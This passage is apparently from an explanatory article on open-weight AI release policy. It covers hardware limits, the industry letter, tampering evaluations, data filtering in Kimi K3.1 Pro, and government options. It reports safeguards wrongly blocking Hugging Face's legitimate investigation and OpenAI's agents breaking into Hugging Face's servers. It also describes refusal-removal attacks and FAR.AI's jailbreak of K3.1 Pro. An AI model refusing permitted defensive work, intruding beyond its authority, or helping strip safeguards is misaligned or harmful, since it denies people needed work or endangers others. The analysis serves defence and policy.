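Hardware limits who can run and edit an open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. GCG and embedding attacks need additional memory for back-propagation. A well-funded group can rent suitable machines, but the models that an ordinary person can run and edit at home are much smaller and usually less capable. The tests in which a model loses its refusals within minutes mostly concern those smaller models, so it would be a mistake to assume that the same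 attacker could edit Kimi K3 as easily.

A lag also gives defenders time. If companies use the best closed models to find and repair flaws in their software, an open-weight model that can find the same flaws four months later will be less dangerous, provided people have installed the repairs. The lag helps less against biological threats, where a software update can't fix the weakness.

### The case for release

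In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. As CBS News reports, the companies accepted that these models carry "real and distinct risks". They argued that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Analysing an attack can require nearly the same requests as carrying one out, so safeguards against attackers may also block a victim's investigation. A provider could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, but the defenders would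 need to arrange that access before an emergency.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed with the signatories, writing that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier. Both sides have commercial interests in the question, since some of the signatories profit when more people run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

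The benefit to research is easier to document. Outsiders generally can't run embedding attacks, measure refusal directions or test unlearning on a closed model, and nearly all the published experiments of these kinds used open-weight models. Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. This is a strong reason to release the weights of some models, but not necessarily of every new one, since much of this research used small models and some of it could run on a provider's machines.

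Models that don't refuse also have legitimate uses. Police can use them to simulate an attack they want to prevent, and security companies can use them to study criminals' methods. The editing program's developer defends them on political grounds, telling NPR that a few companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable for everyone else. He argues that if only governments and large companies had unrestricted models, the imbalance of power could become permanent. People who find that persuasive may accept some added misuse in exchange for wider access, and measurements of jailbreak success can't show that they are wrong.

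### What developers and governments can still do

A developer can't undo a release, so the most useful decisions come before it. The developer should first remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on harmful material and control the start of its answers, as an attacker could, and then measure what it can do. Casper and colleagues call these tests tampering evaluations and consider them necessary for estimating the real risk.

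Such a test measures how much the model's help would matter if it didn't refuse, rather than whether it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. Releasing it adds little risk if an edited copy performs no better than tools that are already available, even if the refusals are easy to remove. But the 99% refusal rate offers little protection if the edited copy performs much better than those tools. According to a person close to Meta who spoke to the Financial Times, the company doesn't release models that it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the danger. The value of such a policy depends on whether the company assesses edited versions as well as the original.

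O'Brien and colleagues' experiments showed that filtering the training data can reduce what an edited model is able to do. Moonshot has since removed cyber-related data from the training of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep its general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions.

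Nobody has independently verified those scores. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering may have slowed the growth in hacking ability but didn't reverse it. FAR.AI also got K3.1 Pro to comply with requests for help with cyber attacks. That result is compatible with the scores, which measure skill rather than willingness. The filtered model could agree to help and then do the job less well than it would have without the filtering.

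Filtering may have another drawback. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material might be too "naive" to detect malicious use. That would matter most on a hosted service, where the model's ability to detect misuse is one of several safeguards. An attacker who has edited out the model's refusals has already removed much of the benefit of that ability.

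A developer can also offer the model through a service it controls before publishing the parameters. This gives it time to see how people use the model and to change its plans while it still can. A hosted trial should let trusted testers do what anyone with the parameters could do, including prefilling and fine-tuning, because they would learn little about those attacks from an ordinary chat page.

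A trial period before the parameters are released is useful only if outsiders can test the model during it and the developer is prepared to delay the release. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the parameters by 4 November. FAR.AI published its results on 9 November, five days after that deadline.

After release, hosting platforms can remove models made specifically for harmful purposes. This makes the models harder to find, although existing copies will still circulate. The editing program's developer told NPR that he is preparing for such removals. Researchers are also working on ways to trace a modified model back to its source. With better tracing, governments could learn which releases contribute to real incidents, which they can't learn from download counts.

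Governments have begun to consider regulating the capabilities themselves. In October 2026, China proposed a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, and limits on exporting AI tools that find vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. Rules like these will have to specify whether publishing a capable model's parameters counts as an export. A country also can't recall copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

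Governments can reduce the harm without controlling the model. Fixing widely used software faster would make AI-assisted cyberattacks less likely to succeed. If suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their orders, they could stop a dangerous purchase whether the customer had used an edited open-weight model, a jailbroken closed model or a library.
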